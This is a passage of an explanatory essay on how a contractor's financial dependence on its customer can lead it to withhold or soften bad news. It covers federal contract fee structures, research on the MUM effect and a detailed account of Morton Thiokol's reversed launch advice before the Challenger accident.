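# Contractor dependence on customers and the withholding of bad news

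## How contracts can make bad news costly to report

Contractor dependence is the degree to which a supplier's income or survival depends on one customer's decisions. It matters for safety because suppliers build the parts, run the tests or inspect the plants, so they often learn of a danger before their customers do, and customers act on what suppliers tell them. Bad news is information about danger, failure, delay or cost that the customer would rather not hear. A supplier that expects to lose money or future work by reporting bad news has a reason to withhold it, delay it, or soften it by understating its seriousness or the supplier's own concern.

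Contractors' dependence on their customers is suspected of having led them to withhold bad news before the loss of two space shuttles, in a failed Navy bomber program and in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The same suspicion arises wherever an auditor is paid by the firm it inspects, and it now extends to companies that sell AI systems to hospitals or governments and to those that test AI systems for their makers. The suspicion is easy to raise, but nearly every contractor depends on somebody and many report problems anyway, so it takes some care to say when dependence has actually kept a customer from learning of a problem.

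### How a supplier comes to depend on its customer

The simplest measure of a contractor's dependence on a customer is the share of its revenue that comes from that customer. Suppose a company makes 80 percent of its sales to one agency. It has hired engineers and built a plant to suit the agency, and it can't easily switch either to other work. If the agency leaves, the company will probably close. A company that makes only 2 percent of its sales to the same agency can absorb the loss and find another buyer. Even if the two companies hold identical contracts, a threat to end the contract is much more serious for the first.

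The threat returns at regular intervals with renewal, the award of follow-on work to the supplier that already holds the contract. Holding one contract gives a supplier no claim to the next. In US federal purchasing, for instance, a contractor on a "term" contract supplies an agreed level of effort for an agreed period and collects a fixed fee if the government finds the performance satisfactory. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the government's revised text on contract types, any further period is a new acquisition with new cost and fee arrangements. A displeased agency can therefore wait for the period to end and buy from someone else, without penalizing the contractor.

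That assumes there is someone else. Where only one company makes a product, the customer depends on the supplier about as much as the supplier depends on the customer, and a threat to leave is mostly bluff. A second source, meaning a rival brought in to make what one company has made alone, changes that. Customers have good reasons to want one, such as a lower price and protection against a fire or a strike. The side effect is that the original supplier's next piece of bad news may arrive while the customer is deciding how to split its orders. (There is an effect in the other direction too. A rival that understands the product may tell the customer what the original supplier leaves out.)

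### Three ways of paying a supplier

Within a contract, the contractor also depends on how the customer calculates the contractor's profit. The three arrangements that matter most here are the fixed-price contract, the incentive fee and the award fee. The examples that follow use a job that should cost about $100 million, and all their dollar figures are invented.

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier bears costs above an agreed price or ceiling. In the simplest version, the firm-fixed-price contract, the price does not change with the supplier's costs. Suppose the price is $110 million and the supplier expects to make $10 million. A late test then reveals a weak joint that would cost $15 million to repair. If the supplier repairs it, the customer still pays $110 million and the supplier loses $5 million. Telling the customer about the joint would not change the price, but it would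 make the repair very hard to avoid, so the supplier is most tempted to keep quiet when the repair is expensive.

An **incentive fee** is profit that rises or falls by a formula fixed in the contract, usually tied to cost, delivery or measured performance. *Subpart 16.4* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most US federal purchasing, describes the usual form, in which the parties agree on a target cost, a target fee, a minimum and a maximum fee, and a rule for moving between them. Suppose the target cost is $100 million and the target fee is $8 million, and the supplier loses 20 cents of fee for every dollar above the target cost and gains 20 cents for every dollar below it. If the job costs $110 million, the customer reimburses the cost and pays a fee of $6 million. If it costs $90 million, the fee is $10 million. An official's irritation doesn't change the fee, but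 a redesign that raises the cost reduces it, so a supplier may be slow to announce that one is necessary.

**Award fee.** An award fee is profit that the customer grants after judging the supplier's performance, largely at its own discretion. Agencies are supposed to use it where the work is too complex or uncertain for objective targets. The customer writes a plan with criteria, a board of officials reviews the supplier's work at intervals, often of six months or a year, and a designated official settles the amount. The federal rule ties each rating to a share of the money available. For a period with a pool of $10 million, the shares in FAR work out like this:

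| Rating | Share of the pool | Fee from $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | $9.1–10 million |
| Very good | 76–90% | $7.6–9 million |
| Good | 51–75% | $5.1–7.5 million |
| Satisfactory | No more than 50% | Up to $5 million |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Nothing |

A supplier whose rating falls from the top of "excellent" to 60 percent, which is within "good", loses $4 million. The rules prohibit rollover, which would let the supplier earn that money in a later period. A supplier whose overall performance is below satisfactory earns no award fee. The rating is solely at the government's discretion.

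Under a cost formula, a supplier loses money because of the problem itself, but under a discretionary award fee it may also lose money because of what the customer thinks of a supplier that brings problems. Discretion can also help, since an official who values early warning is free to reward it, which a cost formula cannot do. It is unclear how much pressure award fees have put on suppliers in practice, because GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), an audit by the office that investigates spending for Congress, found that the Defense Department had paid billions in such fees regardless of results. The codified text of DFARS, the Defense Department's supplement to the federal rules, also provides for reducing or denying the award fee of a contractor that jeopardizes health or safety. Such a clause gives a contractor a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason not to volunteer the fact once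 harm has happened.

These rules are being rewritten. The older text is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026) the Defense Department told its contracting officers to use the revised text from March 16, 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the overhaul's model texts. It adds that the FAR Council formally proposed the rewrite of this part on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final rule. Under both versions, the government decides award fees at its discretion, pays none for performance below satisfactory, and cannot roll unearned fees over to a later period.

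The larger change is that fixed-price contracts are now the default under *FAR Overhaul*. An agency's head must approve most other contracts above a threshold, which is $100 million at the Defense Department and $35 million at NASA. The rule exempts research and development, pre-production development of major systems, and fixed-price contracts with award fees based only on factors other than cost. More suppliers will therefore pay for their own cost overruns, and agencies will still grade some of them at their discretion.

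### Reluctance without a contract

People hold back bad news even when no money is at stake, and any explanation of why contractors stay silent has to allow for this. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this tendency the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

In their experiment, as described in *The MUM Effect*, a summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab, participants believed they were there to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once because there was very good news for him or, in the other version, very bad news. The experimenters left, and a confederate playing Lester walked in. Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) report in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester he had a message. When the news was good, 82 percent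 also told him so, but when it was bad only 26 percent did, even after he asked whether they knew anything more about the call.

Most of the participants with bad news passed on the part of the message that was easy to deliver but left out the part that mattered. As far as these results show, they did not lie about it.

In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee varied the listener. As Head and colleagues recount, every participant passed good news to the person it concerned, but only half passed on bad news. When the listener was a neutral third party, 85 percent mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. People will talk about bad news quite freely, then, as long as the listener isn't the person it hurts, who for a contractor is usually the customer.

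*On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) gives two explanations for why people hesitate. Messengers may dread the recipient's distress, or they may fear that the recipient will think less of them. Only the fear of being judged resembles a contractor's fear of losing its contract. A 1987 experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, in which participants had to give people their test results, supports that explanation. According to The Decision Lab, participants who believed that the test-taker could see them were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones, while those who believed they were unseen delivered both at the same speed. The fear has some basis. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which people imagined hearing the result of a skin biopsy with two nurses present. When the news was bad, they liked the nurse who delivered it less, but felt no differently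 about the nurse who was there to book the next appointment. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected.

The evidence is mixed, and some reluctance to pass on bad news seems to remain even when the messenger has nothing to lose. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017), an experiment with 309 people, reported results that fitted private discomfort at upsetting the recipient better than a display for the recipient's benefit. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. When the message was important, finders in every city except Madrid sent on more of the cards with good news than with bad. The finders were strangers to the person named on the card, so they had no reputation with that person to protect.

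The reluctance to pass on bad news may be weaker in people whose job is to report it. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who had to tell subordinates about budget decisions. The researchers expected the managers to send refusals by memo, but the managers chose to deliver them in person significantly more often than by phone or memo. The explicit instructions to pass the news on may explain this, as may the managers' rank, since their subordinates could do little to them. Still, a duty to report doesn't remove the reluctance entirely. Dibble cites a 1971 study of an agency for aid to the disabled, whose staff took longer to communicate a decision when it was a refusal. In one of Dibble's own experiments, people who had to report someone's test score cast doubt on the test itself, but only when the score was low.

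Employees' reports to their supervisors are closer to the contractor's case. In 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a large public utility about how often they passed on only some information, stressed some parts and skimmed others, withheld useful parts, or altered it when reporting to their supervisors. As The Decision Lab reports, employees who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor supportive distorted information less, and those who were unsure of their own role distorted it more. The answers were anonymous self-reports, and the respondents were a utility's clerks and managers, not a company that could lose a contract. None of these studies put a renewal or a fee at risk, but they provide a baseline, since a supplier with no financial reason to withhold or soften bad news would still do some of both.

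### When silence pays

A simple model shows what money adds to that baseline. Imagine a supplier that has found a possible danger and cares only about its own profit. If it reports the danger, the chance that the customer renews the contract falls by *d*. The renewal is worth *V* in profit, so reporting costs the supplier *d* × *V* on average. If it keeps quiet, it loses nothing unless harm follows and somebody traces the harm back to it. Let *p* be the chance of harm if the supplier stays silent, *a* the chance that investigators trace the harm to the supplier, and *L* its loss in that event. Silence then pays when

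*d* × *V* > *p* × *a* × *L*

In an invented example, reporting cuts the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points (*d* = 0.2) and the renewal is worth $50 million, so the left side is $10 million. The chance of tracing is 80 percent and the loss is $500 million, so the right side is *p* × $400 million. The two sides are equal when *p* is 2.5 percent. A supplier acting purely out of self-interest does better to stay silent when *p* is below that level and to report when it is above.

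So the model predicts that dependent suppliers will withhold news of unlikely but grave dangers, not all bad news. These dangers are also the hardest for engineers to prove. A 2 percent chance of losing an aircraft is appalling, but a purely selfish supplier in this example would not report it.

The threshold depends on the contract and the size of the company. If the renewal is worth $200 million instead of $50 million, staying silent is profitable up to a 10 percent chance of harm. If the renewal is worth $50 million but the supplier also expects to lose $4 million of award fee, as in the earlier sum, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. A company worth only $100 million would go bankrupt before it lost $500 million, so its *L* is $100 million and its threshold is 12.5 percent. The formula includes harm to passengers or patients only to the extent that it costs the supplier money.

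A supplier that applies the threshold to one danger at a time can end up with a policy that reduces even its own profits. Suppose that renewal is otherwise certain, that each report cuts the remaining chance of it by a fifth, and that the supplier finds four separate dangers, each with a 2 percent chance of harm. Each danger alone falls below the threshold. But reporting all four costs about $29.5 million on average, because the supplier can lose the renewal only once, while staying silent about all four costs $32 million.

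Softening a warning is harder to capture. A mild warning in an appendix may do little damage to the renewal, and the supplier can point to it after an accident, so softening lowers *d* and may also lower *L*. A supplier that thinks this way can do better by softening the warning than by staying silent or being candid, which is a reason to check how a warning was worded as well as whether one exists.

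The model's largest omission is honest error. The supplier's engineers may look at the same data and sincerely conclude that the danger is small. The model also leaves out professional duty, which leads some people to report bad news regardless of the calculated gain or loss, and the value of a reputation for candor. A customer that has learned to trust a supplier's warnings may be more likely to renew after hearing one, in which case *d* is negative and the supplier never gains by staying silent. Finally, the model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who edits a report may be thinking of this year's bonus and not expect to be there when the harm comes.

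### Four questions

All of this makes it tempting to reason backward from a silence to a motive. A supplier said little, it had a contract to lose, and so it said little because of the contract. That inference is too quick. Four questions help to slow it down:

1. What did the supplier know?
2. What did it tell?
3. What could the customer take away?
4. What shows that this changed the message?

A supplier that did not know of a danger cannot have concealed it, whatever the terms of its contract. If it knew and gave a plain warning, and the customer went ahead anyway, the failure is the customer's. Establishing what the supplier knew and what it told the customer requires test records, memos and the reports that the customer actually received. Hindsight can distort how this evidence is read, because a worry that one engineer raised among fifty others looks much clearer after an accident.

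The size of the fee, the renewal date and the presence of a rival show what the customer could take away, and therefore what motive the supplier had to withhold bad news. That motive does not show what the supplier knew or told the customer, or whether the prospect of loss changed the message. Because the supplier also depended on its customer on the days it reported problems, dependence alone cannot explain why it failed to report them on another day. Honest error, ordinary reluctance or confusion could each produce the same silence.

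Showing that dependence changed the message requires different evidence. A memo that gives the contract renewal as a reason for cutting a paragraph would be enough. A warning that weakens after the customer complains, while the data stay the same, is suggestive, though the customer may simply have argued well. A comparison between suppliers that knew similar things but had different amounts to lose is better evidence. The best test is to change what the supplier stands to lose and see whether its reports change, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Accident investigators can almost never do this, so they have to work from documents and what the people involved remember.

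## Challenger and Morton Thiokol's reversed advice

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster. The evening before, Morton Thiokol, which made the joint, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold, but by midnight it had sent NASA a signed recommendation to go ahead. The only evidence of why the company changed its advice is documents and people's memories, but both are plentiful because a presidential commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers questioned the people involved within weeks.

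### What Thiokol knew

Thiokol shipped each booster's motor by rail from Utah to Florida in segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap to seal it. The pressure also bent the metal of the joint and widened the gap, so the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. If it sealed too late, the metal might already have moved away from the secondary ring, leaving nothing to hold back the gas.

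Engineers first found a scorched O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. *The Challenger Accident* (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a chapter in NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, describes how they came to accept the damage. Marshall managed Thiokol's contract. The original standard allowed no erosion of the rings, but flights kept succeeding despite erosion, and by 1984 a Marshall review board was prepared to accept some. The board reasoned that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inch on the next flight, and that rings with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed in the laboratory.

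Cold made the rubber stiff and slow to spring back. On a launch in January 1985 the rings were at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Soot blew past several primary rings, and for the first time heat damaged a secondary ring in one of the joints between segments. Thiokol told Marshall the next month that cold made erosion more likely but that the joints were acceptable for flight. That summer Thiokol's engineers tested how well a compressed ring sprang back. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol reported these results to Marshall on August 9, 1985, and added that it had no reason to suspect the primary seal would ever fail.

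Thiokol told its customer, Marshall, about the cold, though in mild terms. For a briefing at NASA headquarters ten days later, Thiokol had drafted a conclusion that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. According to Dunar and Waring, Marshall evidently told the company to remove that sentence.

Inside Thiokol the language was much stronger. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of its experts on the rings, warned managers of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order". In October the manager of the team working on the seals wrote "HELP!" in a report complaining of constant delays. Marshall's officials never saw the team's alarmed memos. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) records that in August Thiokol told NASA headquarters it was safe to keep flying the existing design as long as the joints passed certain checks.

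### The evening of January 27

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) gives a timeline of what followed. At 12:36 p.m. on January 27, NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. About half an hour later, a Marshall manager asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold forecast, so NASA, the customer, raised the subject first.

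By mid-afternoon Thiokol's engineers in Utah had met and were alarmed. They telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project and had gone to Florida for the launch. McDonald got a forecast of about 26°F at launch time and told them to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. He wanted the company to recommend a launch temperature, and wanted the recommendation to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

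In the first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, took this as advice to delay. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects and was also on the call, thought Thiokol had raised some questions that needed looking into. They arranged a longer call with more people and written charts.

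That call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On the cold flight of January 1985, jet-black grease had covered 110 degrees of the ring's circumference on one motor. Someone on the call objected that a flight at 75°F had also let soot through. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had let through much more, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. Lund then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

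Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, for his view. Kilminster said that, given what the engineers had recommended, he could not recommend a launch. Mulloy replied that nothing in the charts changed the reasoning behind earlier shuttle flights. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled", a word he later told the commission referred to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. Mulloy also objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Dunar and Waring quote him as asking whether Thiokol wanted NASA to wait until April. Mulloy conceded that he might have used some of those words but doubted that they had gone out over the telephone line.

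Although Hardy was appalled, he also said he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. Thiokol could therefore probably have stopped the launch by repeating the objection it had just made.

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus in Utah lasted about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, opened by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Boisjoly recalled that nobody in the room spoke in favor of launch, although some colleagues said afterward that they would have supported it. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management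 hat".

Four managers made the decision: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the space division. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring would be in position. Mason also recalled learning in the caucus that rings with an eighth of an inch cut out of them had still sealed in tests, a point that had not come across earlier.

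Around 11:00 Kilminster came back on the line and read from a notepad that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. As the senior Thiokol official in Florida, McDonald expected to have to sign it, but he refused, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. While they waited for the fax, McDonald told the NASA managers in the room that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry.

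Thiokol had already told Marshall at length about the danger of the cold, but Kilminster's final message left out that the engineers who knew the joint best still opposed the launch. Marshall's managers had not heard the caucus because all the sites had muted their lines, though McDonald's objections should have made them wonder.

The customer then did not pass the news on. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about rough seas and ice, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior officials told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

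### Rockwell's warning about ice

A second contractor's warning grew weaker before it reached NASA. Rockwell International was the main contractor for the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew. NASA had left water running on the launch tower overnight to keep the pipes from freezing, and large amounts of ice had formed. Rockwell feared that pieces would strike the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles at ignition. It gave this warning at a 9:00 a.m. meeting on January 28, less than three hours before the launch. Accounts of the accident sometimes mistakenly treat this warning and Thiokol's as one.

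Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, had phoned from California with instructions to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president at the meeting, recalled first saying that Rockwell could not "100 percent assure" that it was safe to fly, and then repeating this without the "100 percent". His colleague Martin Cioffoletti told NASA that Rockwell lacked the data to predict where the ice would go. Aldrich, who led the meeting, remembered that Glaysher would not give an unqualified go-ahead because of a small additional risk, but did not ask NASA to stop the launch. A NASA engineer said Rockwell had not sounded the way it normally did when it objected to a launch.

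The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but the House Committee on Science and Technology found that Rockwell had "properly conveyed" its inability to predict what the ice would do. Both findings can be right, because Rockwell passed on its uncertainty but not the conclusion Petrone had drawn from it.

The ice did not cause the accident, and none of the Rockwell witnesses tied the company's wording to its contracts. Rockwell's vice president of engineering, John Peller, had told NASA by telephone that serious damage was probably unlikely, though he could not rule it out. The company may therefore have worded its warning mildly without any thought of money.

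### What NASA could take away

Thiokol had much more at stake than one launch. *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* (Los Angeles Times, February 1986) reported analysts' estimates that NASA brought the company $300 million to $400 million a year, which the company did not dispute. Thiokol had been the only maker of the shuttle's solid rocket motors since the 1970s. Talks on the next contract, for enough motors for 60 missions, had begun two weeks before the launch. Russell Bardos, a NASA manager, thought the talks would have taken about two more weeks.

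NASA had also just announced that it wanted a second source. Dunar and Waring attribute this to lobbying by Thiokol's competitors and to Congress's wish for a secure supply of motors for military payloads, not to any particular unhappiness with Thiokol. Under the rules of December 26, 1985, a rival might have to invest as much as $100 million with no guarantee of a contract. But NASA could help rivals by publishing Thiokol's blueprints, and it planned to split its orders between suppliers. Thiokol told NASA that a second source was unnecessary, but Bardos said that the announcement had some influence in lowering the company's asking price.

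GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) explains that Thiokol was working under a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract at the time of the Challenger launch. NASA reimbursed the company's costs and a formula determined its profit, so Marshall's managers could not have marked Thiokol down for being difficult. Dunar and Waring make a common error in calling it an "incentive-award fee contract", which makes NASA's hold over Thiokol look more direct than it was. Before July 1983 Thiokol did have an award fee, and NASA rated its work "Excellent-Plus" or "Superior"; it had one again after the accident.

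| Period | Thiokol's fee | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to mid-1983 | Award fee | NASA's ratings of its performance |
| July 1983 to the accident | Incentive fee | A formula based mainly on cost |
| After the accident, to October 1987 | Fixed fee | $10.5 million, paid while the two sides negotiated |
| After October 1987 | Base fee and award fee | $11.3 million in installments, and up to $26.4 million after NASA's evaluations |

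Dunar and Waring quote a 1990 article by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, which says that Thiokol's incentive fee for cost and delivery could reach 14 percent of the contract's value, while its award fee for safety could reach only 1 percent. The House Committee on Science and Technology gives the same percentages, but for a separate contract to prepare shuttles for flight. The error probably arose because the committee's report discusses Thiokol's contract in the next paragraph.

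Thiokol kept 60 cents of every dollar by which its costs came in below the target, and could lose up to 40 cents of fee on every dollar above it. In January 1986 it expected to finish $18 million below the target, which would have earned it $10.8 million. Because the work was about 65 percent complete, the later settlement credited it with $6.9 million. Federal auditors afterward found that part of the saving was not real, because Thiokol had overstated the original price.

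The formula did reward motors that worked. Thiokol's fee would rise by 12.5 percent if every motor performed successfully, and the company had earned $2.4 million for the first seven sets. NASA could deduct $10 million if a motor that failed to meet its specifications caused the loss of a crew or a shuttle.

The $10 million penalty was small next to the business at stake, amounting to between 2.5 and 3.3 percent of a year's revenue from NASA. It looks more serious when measured against profit. It was about a fifth of the $47.8 million in fees Thiokol had earned on its work before the accident, and slightly more than the $9.3 million it had earned from the incentives. The House committee's figure of roughly $75 million for Thiokol's incentive fee is hard to reconcile with these numbers. It is probably an estimate of the whole fee, which GAO says could have reached $84.4 million.

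None of this gave Thiokol a reason to recommend launching that morning. The contract penalized late delivery of motors, at $100,000 to $200,000 each, but Thiokol had already delivered these. Under the contract, a day's launch delay would apparently have cost it nothing, while a lost mission could cost it $10 million. If money influenced the advice, the next contract was the more likely reason.

The formula may better explain the months before the accident. Thiokol kept 60 cents of every dollar it saved, so it had little reason to spend heavily on a fault that it believed to be harmless. The House committee asked why the company had not pursued a short-term repair that Thompson proposed in 1985. Thompson testified that the work would probably have delayed deliveries by a month or two. Thiokol had put only five of its 2,500 engineers on the seal team full-time. Members of the team said that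 to get more money from NASA, the company would have had to file a change request and so admit that its design had failed. GAO notes that NASA was already paying Thiokol's costs and a fee for redesigning the joint, so the company can't have been entirely without money for the work.

### Whether the contract changed the advice

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". A company may accommodate a customer out of fear, habit or respect for the customer's judgment, so this is not a finding that Thiokol feared for its contract, though readers often take it as one. Dunar and Waring also point out that the commission overlooked the plan for a second source altogether. The House committee held that Marshall's initial response caused Thiokol's managers to discount proper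 technical concerns, but it did not say that they were thinking of the contract's renewal.

The order of events supports both bodies' limited findings. Thiokol gave its first recommendation when the contract talks were already under way and the rival was already a threat, so dependence alone did not keep it quiet. It then heard that its customer was appalled, and it reversed its advice within about half an hour of leaving the call. The managers had a new argument or two to consider, but no new measurements of how the joint would behave at 26°F. It is hard to believe that they would have reconsidered if Marshall had simply thanked them for the warning.

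Thiokol denied that the contract had anything to do with its reversal. Its spokesman, Thomas Russell, said that no competitor could start taking business away for at least five years, and that "we're going to have the contract" as long as the shuttle program continued. This reply deserves weight, because nobody else was ready to make the motors and NASA could not fly without them. But NASA intended to take competing bids when the new contract expired in 1988 or 1989, sooner than Russell's five years. NASA could also hurt Thiokol without replacing it, by bargaining harder over the price, as it was already doing, or by giving a rival a larger share of later orders.

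Some evidence also suggests that Thiokol's managers felt secure. In October 1985 Boisjoly complained in writing that upper management "apparently feels that the SRM [solid rocket motor] program is ours for sure". If that was true, complacency about the customer was slowing the repair, which is nearly the opposite of fear. But Boisjoly wrote this almost three months before the rules for a second source came out, and the mood may have changed.

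The managers who reversed the advice gave different accounts of Marshall's influence. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The managers looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find it. Lund said he did not realize until days later that the roles had switched. Mason played down the pressure, saying that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks "didn't make that much difference" to his own thinking and probably affected the engineers more than the managers, who dealt with people all the time. This is odd, because only the managers changed their position.

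Neither of them mentioned the next contract in these answers, but they were unlikely to volunteer it. McDonald is a better witness on this point because he had opposed the launch and had no decision to defend. In the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), McDonald testified that he had felt pressure and explained why. In earlier reviews, Marshall had questioned him closely about even minor defects, and he had had to show that the hardware was ready. This time the contractor had to show that it was not ready, and the NASA managers had spoken strongly. When Rogers asked about any other pressure, McDonald said there had been none.

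That answer carries some weight, because McDonald had been at Marshall only the week before, negotiating the next contract. He was as likely as anyone at Thiokol to have the renewal in mind that evening, yet he argued hardest with NASA and refused to sign the launch recommendation. But he was in Florida during the caucus, and he told the commission to ask the people who had made the decision. His testimony shows that the contract talks did not silence everyone who knew about them, but not what Mason was thinking in Utah.

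Mulloy denied that Marshall had reversed the burden of proof. In his view, NASA had accepted the same risk since it first saw erosion, and Marshall had only questioned a contractor that wanted to change the rules at the last minute. The commission's findings about Rockwell count against this. The commission thought NASA also appeared to be requiring Rockwell to prove that the ice made a launch unsafe. If NASA treated two contractors the same way within twelve hours, its own attitude toward launching explains more of what happened than the state of Thiokol's contract talks does.

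Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that NASA and Thiokol went through a "normalization of deviance". Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found a reason to accept it, and treated it as normal on the next flight. Pressure to keep flying shaped what they regarded as normal, but they did not believe that they were risking lives. The book is the best-known case against the view that managers were "amoral calculators" who knew the danger and went ahead for the sake of the schedule or the budget.

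Much of the record fits an honest error. Thiokol's own engineers had judged the joints acceptable after the cold flight of 1985. The House Committee on Science and Technology criticized the contract severely but did not suggest that anyone would have recommended a launch knowing that the seals were a real threat to the mission. An honest error was also easy to make because nobody had properly analyzed the flight record. Dunar and Waring count 20 flights launched at 66°F or above, of which 3 had O-ring trouble in the joints between segments, and 4 flights launched below 63°F, all of which had such trouble. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with trouble is about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the results makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, but Marshall had asked Boisjoly for this kind of number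 and he did not have one.

Vaughan's argument explains why the managers could believe the joint would hold. It explains less well why they changed their advice, since the engineers had lived through the same history of accepted damage and still opposed the launch. Lund had agreed with the engineers at the start of the evening. The managers treated inconclusive data about the seal as a reason to launch, although with seven lives depending on it, they would ordinarily have waited.

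Thiokol's managers may never have thought about the contract renewal that night. A supplier that has answered to one customer for more than a decade can learn to give way without considering the consequences of refusing. Dependence would then have influenced the advice through habit, without appearing in any memo. The payoff model is little help in deciding whether dependence mattered, because it predicts silence about unlikely but grave dangers, and managers who honestly thought this danger unlikely would have acted the same way. There is good evidence that Marshall's displeasure changed what Thiokol said, but much weaker evidence that fear of losing business was the reason.

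Whether the managers were sincere also matters for how to write a contract. A larger penalty for a lost mission would have done little to influence managers who did not expect to lose one. The House committee's idea of rewarding performance was better. The rings had eroded or let gas past more than 25 times before the accident, and Thiokol had never lost any fee for it. If each damaged ring had cost the company money, it would have had a reason to repair the joint even if no one there believed it was dangerous.

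### The settlement

NASA and Thiokol agreed on the principles of a settlement in February 1987 and signed the revised contract on May 9, 1988. According to GAO, NASA could instead have declared a mission failure and deducted the $10 million, required Thiokol to redesign the joint without a fee, or even tried to make the company replace the lost hardware, possibly including the orbiter.

To win any of this in court, NASA would have had to show at least that the joint did not meet its specifications. Marshall's chief counsel believed NASA could show this, but expected Thiokol to contest it. Thiokol was likely to say that the temperature requirements were ambiguous, or that NASA had flown the motor outside them. It might also argue that NASA had waived the requirements by accepting the design.

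In the end Thiokol voluntarily gave up $10 million of its fee, and NASA agreed not to formally conclude that the company was responsible or liable for the accident. NASA officials told GAO that they had considered Thiokol culpable throughout the negotiations.

NASA also reimbursed the cost of an estimated $505 million of redesign and recovery work but paid no fee on it. The contract allowed up to $48.2 million in fees on $446 million of other remaining work. At that rate, Thiokol would have earned up to about $55 million on the redesign, so it lost more from the missing fee than from the penalty. Yet the most Thiokol could earn under the whole contract rose slightly, from $84.4 million to $86 million, even after the $10 million reduction, because the amount of work had grown so much. Thiokol expected further changes to raise the maximum to $109.2 million.

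The contracting officer wanted more flexibility to influence Thiokol's performance, and the new award fee gave NASA discretion it had lacked on the night of the teleconference. Half of the fee depended on the quality and timeliness of specific work, such as a design review or the delivery of a set of motors, and half on broader matters such as cost control and reliability. If Thiokol fell short in one period, NASA could carry half of the unearned money forward to a later period, which current federal rules forbid.

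GAO mentions that Thiokol might also have raised economic duress as a defense, the claim that one party gave in only because the other improperly threatened its finances. Thiokol would have argued that NASA used the talks on the next production contract to obtain the recommendation to launch. It would have had to say that the contract had changed its advice, which its spokesman had denied within a month of the accident, and to accuse a customer whose business it still wanted. The two sides settled, so no court heard the claim.

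## Columbia and the contractor that ran the shuttle

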